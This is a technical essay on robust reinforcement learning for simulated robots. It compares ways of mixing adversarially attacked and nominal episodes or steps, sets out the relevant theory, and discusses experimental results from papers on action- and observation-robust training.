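Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes ten steps and gives a reward of 10, or 0 if any step is attacked. The safe route gives a reward of 8 whatever the adversary does. Let $p$ be the share of attacked episodes and $\alpha$ the share of attacked steps.

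With $p = 0.1$ and an adversary that attacks every step of its episodes, the short route's average return is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. This is higher than the safe route's 8, so the agent learns the short route. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step independently has a 10% chance of being attacked, and the robot gets its reward of 10 only if it completes all ten steps without an attack. The short route's average return is then $10 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 3.5$, so the agent learns the safe route. On the short route, the adversary attacks a tenth of all steps under both rules, but the attacks occur in a tenth of episodes under the episode rule and in 65% of episodes under the step rule.

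The agent switches to the safe route when the short one is worth less than 8. Under the episode rule, the threshold is $p = 0.2$, where $10(1-p) = 8$. Under the step rule, it is $\alpha \approx 0.022$, where $10(1-\alpha)^{10} = 8$. If the short route took 1,000 steps, the threshold for $p$ would still be 0.2, but the threshold for $\alpha$ would drop to about 0.0002.

The step rule isn't always harsher. If each attacked step took away 1 point instead of the whole reward, the short route would be worth 9 under either rule. If the robot failed only after three attacked steps in a row, it would average about 9.9 under the step rule and still 9 under the episode rule. Which rule is harsher depends on whether the robot can recover from an isolated attack. Ayabe and colleagues' paper applies $q$ per episode in the text but per step in the pseudocode, so it is unclear what the robot was trained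 to do.

### A share of episodes

Under the episode rule, the agent maximises a weighted average of two returns:

$$F_p(\pi) = (1-p)\,J_{\text{nom}}(\pi) + p\,\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

Here $J_{\text{nom}}(\pi)$ is the nominal return of policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi, \nu)$ is its return against adversary $\nu$. Setting $p = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $p = 1$ gives the max-min objective. The formula assumes the adversary has found the worst attack within its limit. If the adversary is weaker or fixed, the second term is the return against that adversary.

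*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) develops theory for the fixed case. In each episode, the agent faces one of $M$ environments, drawn with known probabilities, and isn't told which. Its objective is the probability-weighted sum of its returns in all $M$. For two environments with weights $1-p$ and $p$, this is the formula above without the minimum.

With these weights, a change of policy that loses one point of nominal return improves the objective only if it gains more than $(1-p)/p$ points under attack. That threshold is nine points at $p = 0.1$ and four at $p = 0.2$. Moving from the short route to the safe one loses 2 points of nominal return and gains 8 under attack, so the best policy switches at exactly $p = 0.2$.

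As $p$ increases, the best policy's nominal return never rises and its return under attack never falls. Both can change abruptly. In the route example, the agent behaves the same way for $p$ between 0 and 0.2, then changes its behaviour completely. An experimenter who tries only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would conclude that $p$ makes no difference.

An agent can also score well on mixed episodes without being robust. At $p = 0.1$, the short route scores 9 even though it fails in every attacked episode. Returns on normal and attacked episodes therefore have to be measured separately.

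### A share of steps

Under the step rule, the agent chooses an action, and with probability $\alpha$ the adversary's choice replaces it. Tessler and colleagues call this a probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the robot's actual behaviour is the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

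and the optimal robust policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The adversary chooses from the agent's own actions, so it can't do anything to the robot that the robot couldn't do to itself.

This is a special case of the robust objective with an uncertainty set. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the nominal transition kernel, and let $P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s)$ be the distribution of next states when the adversary picks the action. From the agent's point of view, choosing $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability

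$$(1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s, a) + \alpha\,P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s)$$

Each possible $\bar\pi$ gives one such kernel, and these kernels form the uncertainty set. The reward changes in the same way, to $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha r^{\bar\pi}$. Tessler and colleagues define the set of kernels and the set of rewards separately, but the equivalence holds only if both use the same $\bar\pi$. Otherwise the adversary could combine the low reward of one action with the bad next state of another, a combination that no real action would produce.

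This is convenient because the designer supplies one number, $\alpha$, instead of a list of masses and frictions. But the resulting set is narrow, because every kernel in it keeps the nominal outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In a deterministic simulator, a heavier torso changes the next state at practically every step, so the set doesn't contain the heavier robot for any $\alpha$ below 1. The guarantee covers occasional wrong actions. Any benefit at unfamiliar masses is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't predict.

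Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the recursion for episodes of fixed length. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best achievable robust return from step $h$ onwards, and let $Q_h(s, a)$ be the expected reward for executing $a$ now plus the value of the state that follows. Then

$$V_h(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_{a} Q_h(s, a) + \alpha \min_{b} Q_h(s, b)$$

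On the short route, an attacked step leads to a value of 0, so the value with $k$ steps left is 0.9 times the value with $k-1$ steps left. Working back from 10 at the goal gives 9, 8.1, 7.29 and eventually 3.49 at the fork.

The maximum and the minimum are in separate terms, so neither player's best action depends on what the other does at that step. The order in which they commit therefore doesn't matter, and neither gains by randomising. Tessler and colleagues prove that, in the discounted problem, a deterministic optimal policy exists and max-min equals min-max even when both players must be deterministic (strong duality).

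Because of this separation, the agent also doesn't hedge within a step. It picks the action with the highest $Q$, as an ordinary agent would, and its caution comes from the values of later states. Next to a cliff edge, one replaced action is fatal, so states near the edge have low values and the agent walks further inland. In a single-step task, the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one for any $\alpha$ below 1.

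Learning this policy is not much harder than learning an ordinary one, at least when states and actions are few enough to list. Liu and colleagues' algorithm trains in a clean simulator and inserts the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$. It keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's value to guide the agent and a pessimistic one to guide the adversary. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, it needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes to get within a small $\epsilon$ of the optimum, which matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning. The general two-player algorithms that Liu and colleagues compare it with need $A$ or $H^2$ times as many episodes.

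### The convergence theorem

Tessler and colleagues also prove that a form of alternating players solves the step-level problem. Each round of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Hold the adversary $\bar\pi_k$ fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. Call the value of this pair $v_k$.
2. Find the policy $\bar\pi'$ that is worst for the agent over one step, using $v_k$ to value the states that follow.
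3. Move the adversary part of the way there: $\bar\pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k + \eta\,\bar\pi'$, with $0 < \eta \le 1$.

If $v^*$ is the equilibrium value, then

$$\lVert v_k - v^* \rVert_\infty \le (1 - \eta + \gamma\eta)\,\lVert v_{k-1} - v^* \rVert_\infty$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error over all states. For a discount factor of 0.99 and full steps ($\eta = 1$), this bound on the error shrinks by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. With $\eta = 0.1$ it takes 693. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate estimation errors better, but they leave the analysis to future work.

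The sequence $v_k$ descends towards $v^*$ without crossing it. The agent's reply in part 1 is optimal against one particular adversary, so $v_k$ is never below $v^*$, and the adversary's move in part 3 can only lower the value. The updates therefore can't overshoot by more each time, as they can in Tanabe and colleagues' quadratic example of players alternating full best replies. The separation in the recursion means the adversary doesn't need to anticipate the agent's next reply in part 2.

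The proof assumes a finite set of states and an exact best reply in every round. Neither condition holds for neural networks trained by a few gradient steps, and Tessler and colleagues describe their deep-learning version as a heuristic.

### Blended actions

In Tessler and colleagues' other criterion, $\alpha$ instead limits the strength of the attack. The robot executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $b$ is the adversary's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary attacks every step at a tenth of full strength.

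The separation no longer holds, because the effect of $b$ depends on $a$. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a task that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The agent wants to be as far from zero as possible in either direction. With $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Who commits first | Best play | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, to one action | Agent plays 1, adversary replies −1, robot executes 0.8 | 0.64 |
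| Adversary, to one action | Adversary plays 0, agent replies 1, robot executes 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Agent, to a coin flip between −1 and 1 | Adversary plays 0 | 0.81 |

A deterministic agent loses 0.17 by committing to its policy first, and randomising recovers the whole loss. Strong duality fails for deterministic policies, and the best robust policy may have to be stochastic. This affects the choice of algorithm because DDPG searches only deterministic policies, while SAC keeps its policy stochastic.

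Training can still converge if it fixes the order of play. The method in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* alternates between evaluating the current policy under the worst bounded error and improving the policy against that error. The paper proves that the policy converges to the optimum of the max-min problem. In this problem the agent commits to a policy first, so the proof doesn't need max-min to equal min-max.

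### A share of updates

The third rule feeds the policy nominal data in some updates and attacked data in others. Let $g_N$ and $g_A$ be the gradients of the nominal and attacked returns at the current parameters $\theta$. Let $H_N$ and $H_A$ be the corresponding Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. A nominal update with step size $h$ gives $\theta + h g_N$. The attacked gradient at this new point is approximately $g_A + h H_A g_N$, so after both updates the parameters are

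$$\theta_{NA} = \theta + h\,(g_N + g_A) + h^2 H_A g_N + O(h^3)$$

The opposite order gives

$$\theta_{AN} = \theta + h\,(g_N + g_A) + h^2 H_N g_A + O(h^3)$$

To first order, alternating between environments follows the summed gradient, whichever environment comes first. Nine nominal updates and one attacked update move the parameters by about $10h\,(0.9\,g_N + 0.1\,g_A)$, which is a step on the episode objective with $p = 0.1$. So with small steps, the update rule favours the short route.

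This equivalence assumes that each batch's gradient is an average over episodes. If the algorithm averages over steps instead, it weights long episodes more heavily. Many PPO implementations also rescale the estimated advantages (how much better each action did than expected) within each batch. If nominal and attacked data are in separate batches, this rescaling changes their relative weight.

The two orders differ by $h^2(H_A g_N - H_N g_A)$, a quantity called the Lie bracket. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives the same expression for training on two datasets in turn. If the order is random, the average second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,\nabla(g_N \cdot g_A)$. This term pushes the parameters towards regions where the two gradients point in similar directions, so improving in one environment also helps in the other. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*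 (2018) derives this effect for successive batches from one task, and *Sequential Reptile* (2021) extends it to successive steps on randomly drawn tasks.

The evidence from reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect that alternation alone will produce such agreement. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* presents Reptile, a method that relies on this effect, and reports negative results in reinforcement learning because training on all tasks jointly was a strong baseline. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) found that Reptile's update was a poor approximation of the true second-order derivative in a reinforcement learning setting. Neither paper studied adversarial environments.

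### Long blocks, PPO and Adam

The expansion is accurate only while the parameters move a short distance between switches. A one-parameter model shows what happens when they move further. Let $\theta$ measure how cautiously a robot walks. Its nominal return is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$, and its return under attack is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$. With equal shares, the average return is highest at $\theta = 0.5$. The table gives the range over which $\theta$ eventually swings when blocks of nominal and attacked updates alternate with a step size of 0.01.

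| Updates per block | After a nominal block | After an attacked block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.268 | 0.732 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The policy stays near the compromise when blocks are short. With blocks of 500, it adapts almost fully to the most recent environment, so the policy the experimenter gets depends on when training stops.

A single PPO "update" is already a long block. With common settings, it collects 2,048 environment steps, splits them into minibatches of 64 and goes through them ten times, which makes 320 gradient steps on data from one environment. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in those steps, so the policy won't swing as far as the table suggests. But clipping also means that the movement in each block no longer reflects the size of the gradient, so the weighted sum is only a rough guide to what training optimises.

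Sweeney's experiments on language models indicate how quickly the local analysis loses accuracy as training continues. He trained a one-billion-parameter model on two text sources in both orders and used the bracket at the starting point to predict which order would give the lower loss on a third source. Over 1,020 trials with plain gradient descent, the prediction was right 93.0% of the time after one step per source, 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. With AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, accuracy after 20 steps was 57.1%.

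Unlike plain gradient steps, optimisers of the Adam family keep a running average of recent gradients (momentum), so a nominal batch continues to influence updates after a switch to the adversarial environment. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* turned momentum off within each task because momentum reduced performance. Adam-family optimisers also divide each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. If the environments alternate quickly, they share the same divisor, which changes the path the parameters take but not the point where the summed gradient is zero. If each environment's block lasts longer than the period over which the optimiser averages, each environment's gradients get their own divisor. An environment with gradients ten times larger then moves the parameters no further than the other does, so the effective weights differ from the stated share.

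Pooling avoids most of these problems. If every minibatch contains nominal and attacked episodes in the chosen proportion, the gradient is the weighted sum of the nominal and attacked gradients, and the order of the two kinds of episode doesn't matter.

### When the gradient can ignore the adversary's reaction

The attacked gradient $g_A$ treats the adversary as a fixed part of the environment, but a change in the policy also changes which attack is worst. Let $\nu^*(\theta)$ be the adversary's best reply to the policy with parameters $\theta$. The worst-case return is $W(\theta) = J(\theta, \nu^*(\theta))$, and its full derivative has two terms:

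$$\frac{dW}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \nu}\,\frac{d\nu^*}{d\theta}$$

If the adversary's best reply is strictly inside the permitted range, no small change in the attack lowers the return, so $\partial J/\partial \nu$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The gradient against the frozen adversary then equals the gradient of the worst-case return. Danskin's theorem extends this result to best replies on the boundary of the range.

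An undertrained adversary doesn't satisfy the condition. The update still improves the policy against that adversary but may lower the worst-case return. The error grows with the adversary's distance from its best response. In mixed training, this error enters only through the attacked term, so its weight is $p$.

The theorem also requires the best reply to be unique. If a push from the left and a push from the right are equally damaging, a gradient step against the left push may make the robot more vulnerable to the right one. This is another argument for training against a population of adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues do.

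Tessler and colleagues' theorem uses the same argument with the roles swapped. Their agent plays the best response and their adversary takes the small step, so the adversary can treat the agent as fixed. Under the step rule, both arrangements have the same target value because strong duality holds. With blended actions and deterministic policies, their target values may differ, such as 0.64 and 0.81 in the quadratic task.

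Their gradient formulas also multiply the agent's gradient by $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's by $\alpha$. With plain gradient steps and equal learning rates, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the adversary's steps a ninth as large as the agent's if the critic is equally steep for both. An adaptive optimiser cancels most of this difference.

### Clean pretraining followed by adversarial training

In the limiting case of long blocks, a policy trains to convergence in the nominal environment, then switches once to training under attack. The first phase supplies a starting point for the second. If the second phase is long enough, training optimises only the attacked return, as if $p$ were 1, even if most training episodes were nominal.

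In the one-parameter model, 1,000 updates of which 100 are under attack can end in very different places, starting from $\theta = 0$:

| Order of updates | Final $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| 900 nominal, then 100 attacked | 0.63 |
| Nine nominal, one attacked, repeated | 0.10 |
| 100 attacked, then 900 nominal | 0.00 |

Each of the three runs uses 10 per cent adversarial data overall. The weighted objective with $p = 0.1$ has its optimum at 0.1, and only the interleaved run ends there. How the adversarial share varies during training is therefore a separate design choice from the total amount.

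Neural networks trained on one task after another show the same dependence on recency. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on two tasks in both orders. The increase in loss on the first task after training on the second almost exactly matched the difference between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this match is nearly guaranteed by the setup, since a network ends close to the optimum for whatever it learned last.

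The network forgot more when the tasks conflicted more. Accuracy on the first of two handwritten-digit tasks dropped by an average of 35 percentage points when the tasks shared the same outputs, and by 1.3 points when each had its own. A robot uses the same motors in both environments, as in the shared-output case. But walking on a firm floor and walking while an adversary pushes have much more in common than two sets of digits with unrelated labels, so the robot should forget less, though Kwapong's experiments include no reinforcement learning.

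### Policies that detect the attack

The calculations so far assume the agent behaves the same way in both environments until something goes wrong. An agent with memory may be able to tell them apart. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes stationary policies, which use only the current state, from history-dependent ones, which can use everything observed so far. Under the episode rule, the history is informative because one attacked step means more will follow.

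Kwon and colleagues give the rule for updating the probability of being under attack when the agent knows how each environment behaves. The probability starts at the share $p$. After every step, the agent multiplies the probability of each environment by how likely that environment was to produce the observed state and reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a foot slips on 50% of steps under attack and on 5% of nominal steps. With $p = 0.1$, one slip raises the probability of attack from 10% to 53%, and a second slip in a row raises it to 92%. The robot can walk fast until it slips and carefully afterwards.

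This changes what mixed training rewards. If the robot in the route example could learn whether it was under attack by taking one harmless step before the fork, it would choose the short route in nominal episodes and the safe one otherwise. At $p = 0.1$ it would average $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 = 9.8$, compared with 9 for the best fixed choice. It would not have to give up nominal return for robustness at any share of adversarial episodes.

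Memory brings no such advantage under the step rule, because each step's attack is drawn independently and earlier attacks don't predict later ones. Tessler and colleagues' theorem also shows that some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

Kwon and colleagues cite proofs that finding the best policy with memory is PSPACE-hard even when all the environments are known, so it is widely believed to have no efficient general solution. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds that storing a history-dependent policy can take exponentially large space. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Kwon and colleagues show that, with $M$ environments, this policy earns at least $1/M$ of the optimal return, which is half for two environments.

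In practice, memory may not help. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that the history-dependent policies found by existing algorithms did worse than the memoryless policies found by its own method. Neural networks instead learn a compressed summary of the past. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks can detect changes in an environment's dynamics. Even a network without memory may detect some evidence of an attack in the current state, such as an unusual sideways velocity.

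A policy of this kind can earn high returns in both training environments without being robust to anything else. It uses its careful gait only when conditions resemble the training attack. If ice causes few early slips, the policy might misclassify it as normal ground until the robot is moving too fast to recover. An adversary that keeps learning could exploit the same weakness by waiting to attack until the robot has sped up.

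## Whether the adversary must be present during data collection

Training on attacked episodes takes many steps. In the experiments of *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues' method for handling falsified observations, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), took 10 million steps on the half-cheetah and 20 million on the ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO.

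Attacked episodes can also teach the agent very little. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots states from 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker facing an unrestrained adversary. In many of them, the walker is low, tilted and barely moving. Both problems would disappear if the agent could collect all its data in the nominal environment and still learn a robust policy.

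### Two places where the adversary can enter

The policy that gathers the data (the behaviour policy) can differ from the policy that training evaluates and improves. The behaviour policy determines which transitions the agent sees, while what the agent learns from them depends on the objective. An adversary can be part of the behaviour policy, the objective, or both.

Ordinary DDPG trains its critic to predict $r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the agent's next action. Tessler and colleagues change the target for an adversary $\bar\pi$ that replaces the agent's action with probability $\alpha$:

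$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s', \pi(s')) + \alpha\,Q(s', \bar\pi(s'))\right]$$

The transition $(s, a, r, s')$ can be collected in a simulator without the adversary, since the adversary appears only in the estimate of the return from $s'$ onward. But the critic must then estimate the value of the adversary's action accurately, even if the agent has never tried a similar action.

Chen and colleagues similarly divide robust methods into "learner-centric" methods, which keep the nominal physics, and "environment-centric" ones, which collect data in perturbed environments. Learner-centric methods can still collect corrupted data. ATLA is in that group because false observations don't change the physics, but its adversary falsifies what the agent sees throughout data collection.

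### Perturbed actions

Tessler and colleagues tested clean collection for both of their adversaries, one that replaces actions and one that blends its own action into every command. In their tuning runs on the hopper, they tried $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 agent updates per adversary update, and three exploration schemes. They trained each configuration with five seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes at masses not used in training.

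Performance peaked at $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 with the replacing adversary and was lower on either side of that range. It showed no clear pattern with the blending adversary, and the one-to-one update ratio finally chosen for that adversary isn't among the ratios listed. Agents trained with the replacing adversary beat ordinary DDPG even without exploration noise, so the adversary's interventions apparently provided enough variety on their own.

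Tessler and colleagues then let the agent alone choose the executed actions and left the updates unchanged. In the paper's curves for the blending adversary, collecting data without the adversary kept most of the improvement, and including it only made training slightly more stable. For the replacing adversary, the improvement disappeared unless the adversary was in both the data and the updates. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

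The size of the perturbations may be part of the reason. If actions range from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the blending adversary can shift an action by at most 0.2. Exploration noise probably produces errors of about that size anyway, so the critic has relevant data. The replacing adversary can change an action from 1 to −1, which a competent agent would rarely try in the same state.

The policy updates also differ. With blending, the agent maximises $Q(s, (1-\alpha)\pi(s) + \alpha\bar\pi(s))$, which contains the adversary's action. With replacement, it maximises $Q(s, \pi(s))$, as in ordinary DDPG, apart from a factor of $1-\alpha$. The agent therefore learns about the adversary only through the critic, so errors in the critic's values for the adversary's actions do more harm. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

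### Perturbed observations

VALT-SAC, the method in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, is designed to need no simulator steps for training an adversary. It derives the attack from the agent's own critic. Let $V(s, \tilde s)$ be the critic's estimate of the return when the robot is in state $s$ but acts on the false observation $\tilde s$. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the adversary picks false observations with probability

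$$\nu(\tilde s \mid s) \propto p(\tilde s \mid s)\,\exp\left(-V(s, \tilde s)/\tau\right)$$

where $p$ is uniform over the observations within the attack limit. At a high temperature $\tau$ the attack is close to random noise, and at a low one it concentrates on the most damaging observations. The paper proves that the adversary's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed, so the adversary needs no critic of its own.

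The updates always assume this adversary, but the designer can choose how often it acts during data collection. The paper varied that rate on two robots, training eight seeds per setting and scoring the median one over 20 episodes, both without an attack and under eight kinds of attack.

| Robot | Collection under attack | Return without attack | Lowest return across attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Ordinary SAC | 10,985 | −51 |
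| Half-cheetah | None | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| Half-cheetah | Half | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| Half-cheetah | All | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | Ordinary SAC | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| Ant | None | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | Half | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | All | 6,069 | 2,908 |

On the half-cheetah, clean collection improved worst-case performance about 40% as much as fully attacked collection. On the ant, the robot trained with clean collection earned almost no reward under attack, even though those runs also penalised the policy for changing its action when the observation shifted slightly. The paper's explanation is that a buffer of favourable samples lets the agent consider an attack for only one step, starting from a stable state. A robot that has acted on false readings for ten consecutive steps may be in a posture the buffer doesn't contain.

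The evidence that constant attack destabilises training is weaker. On the ant, three of eight seeds got stuck in poor policies when all collection was under attack, compared with the usual two of eight, and one extra failure could easily be chance. These failures don't appear in the table because it reports median seeds. When the attack started out nearly random and became less so over training, learning was stable across all seeds, and the lowest return was 3,022.

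The attack used during data collection can differ from the one in the training objective. A second version, VALT-EPS, searches for the worst observation by gradient descent. Searching at every simulator step would be too slow, so it collects data under random noise and runs the search only during updates. On the half-cheetah, with half its data noisy, its lowest return was 4,647, the best of any method in the paper. On the ant, with all its data noisy, it reached only 1,487. Random noise seems to have produced enough of the unusual states that the updates need, at least on the half-cheetah.

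The paper also reports results on the ant after removing the adversary from each part of the update. When the agent no longer practised acting on false observations, training collapsed, and the return without attack dropped from 6,251 to 3 in VALT-EPS and from 3,293 to 993 in VALT-SOFT. Removing the adversary from the critic's target did less harm. With the smoothness penalty, VALT-SOFT's lowest return fell from 2,757 to 1,398, but its return without attack barely changed.

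### Reweighting ordinary trajectories

Advis, the method from *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trains PPO only on episodes without attacks and uses them to estimate the return the agent would have received under attack. It does this with importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to estimate the return of another. If an attack would make a recorded action twice as likely, that action gets twice the weight.

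The calculation has three steps:

1. For each recorded state, compute bounds on the average action the policy could output for any observation within the attack limit.
2. If the recorded action turned out better than expected, assume the attack moves the policy's average as far from it as the bounds allow. If it turned out worse, assume the attack moves the average as close to it as possible. This gives a worst-case probability $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the recorded action.
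3. Multiply the ratios along each trajectory $\tau_i$ and use the product to weight its return $R(\tau_i)$:

$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] R(\tau_i)$$

Suppose a robot steps well 90% of the time and stumbles 10% of the time, and an attack could raise the stumbling rate to 30%. A good step gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and a stumble gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. If a good step earns 10 and a stumble earns 0, the weighted average over single steps is $0.9 \times 0.78 \times 10 \approx 7$, which is the correct return under attack.

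The estimate becomes unreliable over long trajectories. In 20 steps the robot typically stumbles twice, and such a trajectory has a weight of about 0.1. Under attack it would typically stumble six times. Only about one nominal trajectory in 90 contains six or more stumbles, and one with exactly six has a weight of about 22. The estimate therefore depends on a few rare trajectories. With 1,000 steps, the batch would almost certainly contain no trajectories with as many stumbles as the attack typically causes.

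Advis reduces this problem by raising the attack limit gradually over the first 75% of training, computing weights over short windows instead of whole episodes, and clipping extreme weights. It can also weight each reward only by the actions that came before it, or divide by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but reduces the variance. In the paper's ablation, estimators that divided by the sum generally did better against the strongest attacks. Short windows can, however, miss damage that builds up over longer periods.

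Step 2 is also only an approximation. It selects the shift based on the action the agent took, whereas a real adversary has to choose its false observation before the agent acts. The resulting probabilities need not add to 1, so they may not describe any possible attack.

The paper compares Advis with five other PPO methods. Three of them, like Advis, collect clean data. SA-Reg penalises the policy for changing its output when the observation shifts, Radial minimises an upper bound on the PPO loss under attack, and WocaR-RL trains an additional critic to estimate worst-case returns. The other two, ATLA and its variant PA-ATLA, train on attacked episodes. Each method had 2 million training steps and three seeds, and each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives the return without attack, then the lowest return under attack.

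| Method | Data | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | Nominal | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| SA-Reg | Nominal | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | Nominal | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | Nominal | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| ATLA | Attacked | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
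| PA-ATLA | Attacked | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, so training on clean data can be enough for some robustness to false observations. However, its worst-case lead over Radial on the half-cheetah was well within the noise, and it had the lowest return on the hopper when there was no attack. With a batch size similar to that of the other methods, Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as plain PPO, while ATLA took 2.1 times as long and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long.

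The comparison is less favourable to ATLA than earlier ones because it leaves out the smoothness penalty that researchers usually add. In the VALT-SAC paper, ATLA with the penalty had a worst-case score of 3,504 on the half-cheetah, against 2,839 for PPO with the penalty alone. On the ant, ATLA scored lower, at 2,408 against 3,196, even though it used twice as many simulator steps.

### What clean data cannot supply

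These experiments all perturb actions or observations, which doesn't change the simulator's physics. If the robot applies a certain torque in a certain posture, the result is the same whether the agent chose the torque freely, an adversary substituted it, or a false reading led to it. Clean data is therefore valid for learning about the attack, although it may not include the states and actions that matter.

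Pushes and altered friction change which state follows an action. For example, the same torque leads to a different next state on ice than on carpet. In Advis, the transition probabilities cancel out of the importance weights because the attack doesn't change them. They would not cancel if friction changed, and in a deterministic simulator set to carpet, the ice trajectory has zero probability, so no weight can recover it. A critic trained only on carpet data has no examples of the ice transitions either. Unless the trainer has a model of the altered physics, the perturbation has to be present during data collection.

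Theory also shows that more data from the normal environment can't always make up for poor coverage. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that interacts only with the nominal environment but must prepare for a worst case that can move up to a fraction $\rho$ of the next-state probability to other states, including ones the nominal dynamics never reach. For any algorithm, the paper proves, there is a task on which the total shortfall from the best robust policy grows at least in proportion to $\rho H K$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. The average shortfall per episode therefore does not approach zero, however long the agent trains.

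The difficulty goes away if the worst state is known to have a value of exactly zero. In the worst case, the robot then ends up in that state, and the agent can account for this without ever visiting it. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring logarithmic factors. A fall that ends the episode meets the condition if rewards are never negative, but the ant's rewards can be negative, so the ant may not meet it.

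Lu and colleagues also note that the problem doesn't arise if the learner can ask for the outcome of any action in any state. Many simulators can start an episode from an arbitrary posture. Starting some nominal episodes from the off-balance states that attacks produce might fill much of the gap for perturbed actions and observations, but none of the experiments here tested this.

### Splitting parallel environments

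If some attacked data is needed, the simplest arrangement is to run several copies of the simulator and give the adversary a fixed number of them. With eight copies and two under attack, exactly a quarter of the steps in every batch are attacked. If attacked episodes last 250 steps and nominal ones 1,000, though, 57% of episodes are attacked.

This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and none of these papers compares a fixed split with random switching. Advis ran five parallel copies of the environment while the other methods ran two, but all five were nominal.

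Many implementations also rescale observations by their running mean and standard deviation. The VALT-SAC paper uses the agent's own rescaling to set the size of the attack. If attacked episodes make the robot's postures more varied, the standard deviations grow, and the same numerical limit allows larger errors in physical units. Two agents trained on different mixes of normal and attacked episodes may therefore face attacks of different physical size, even when they are tested with the same numerical limit.

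### One critic or two

When the adversary can replace the agent's action at any step with the same probability, one critic is enough, because an attack on one step doesn't change the chance of an attack on the next. Tessler and colleagues use one critic and one replay buffer for both players. When the adversary attacks whole episodes, the same state has two values, one in nominal episodes and one in attacked ones. If those values are 900 and 300, and a quarter of the data comes from attacked episodes, a single critic will learn a value of about 750, which is too low for nominal episodes and too high for attacked ones.

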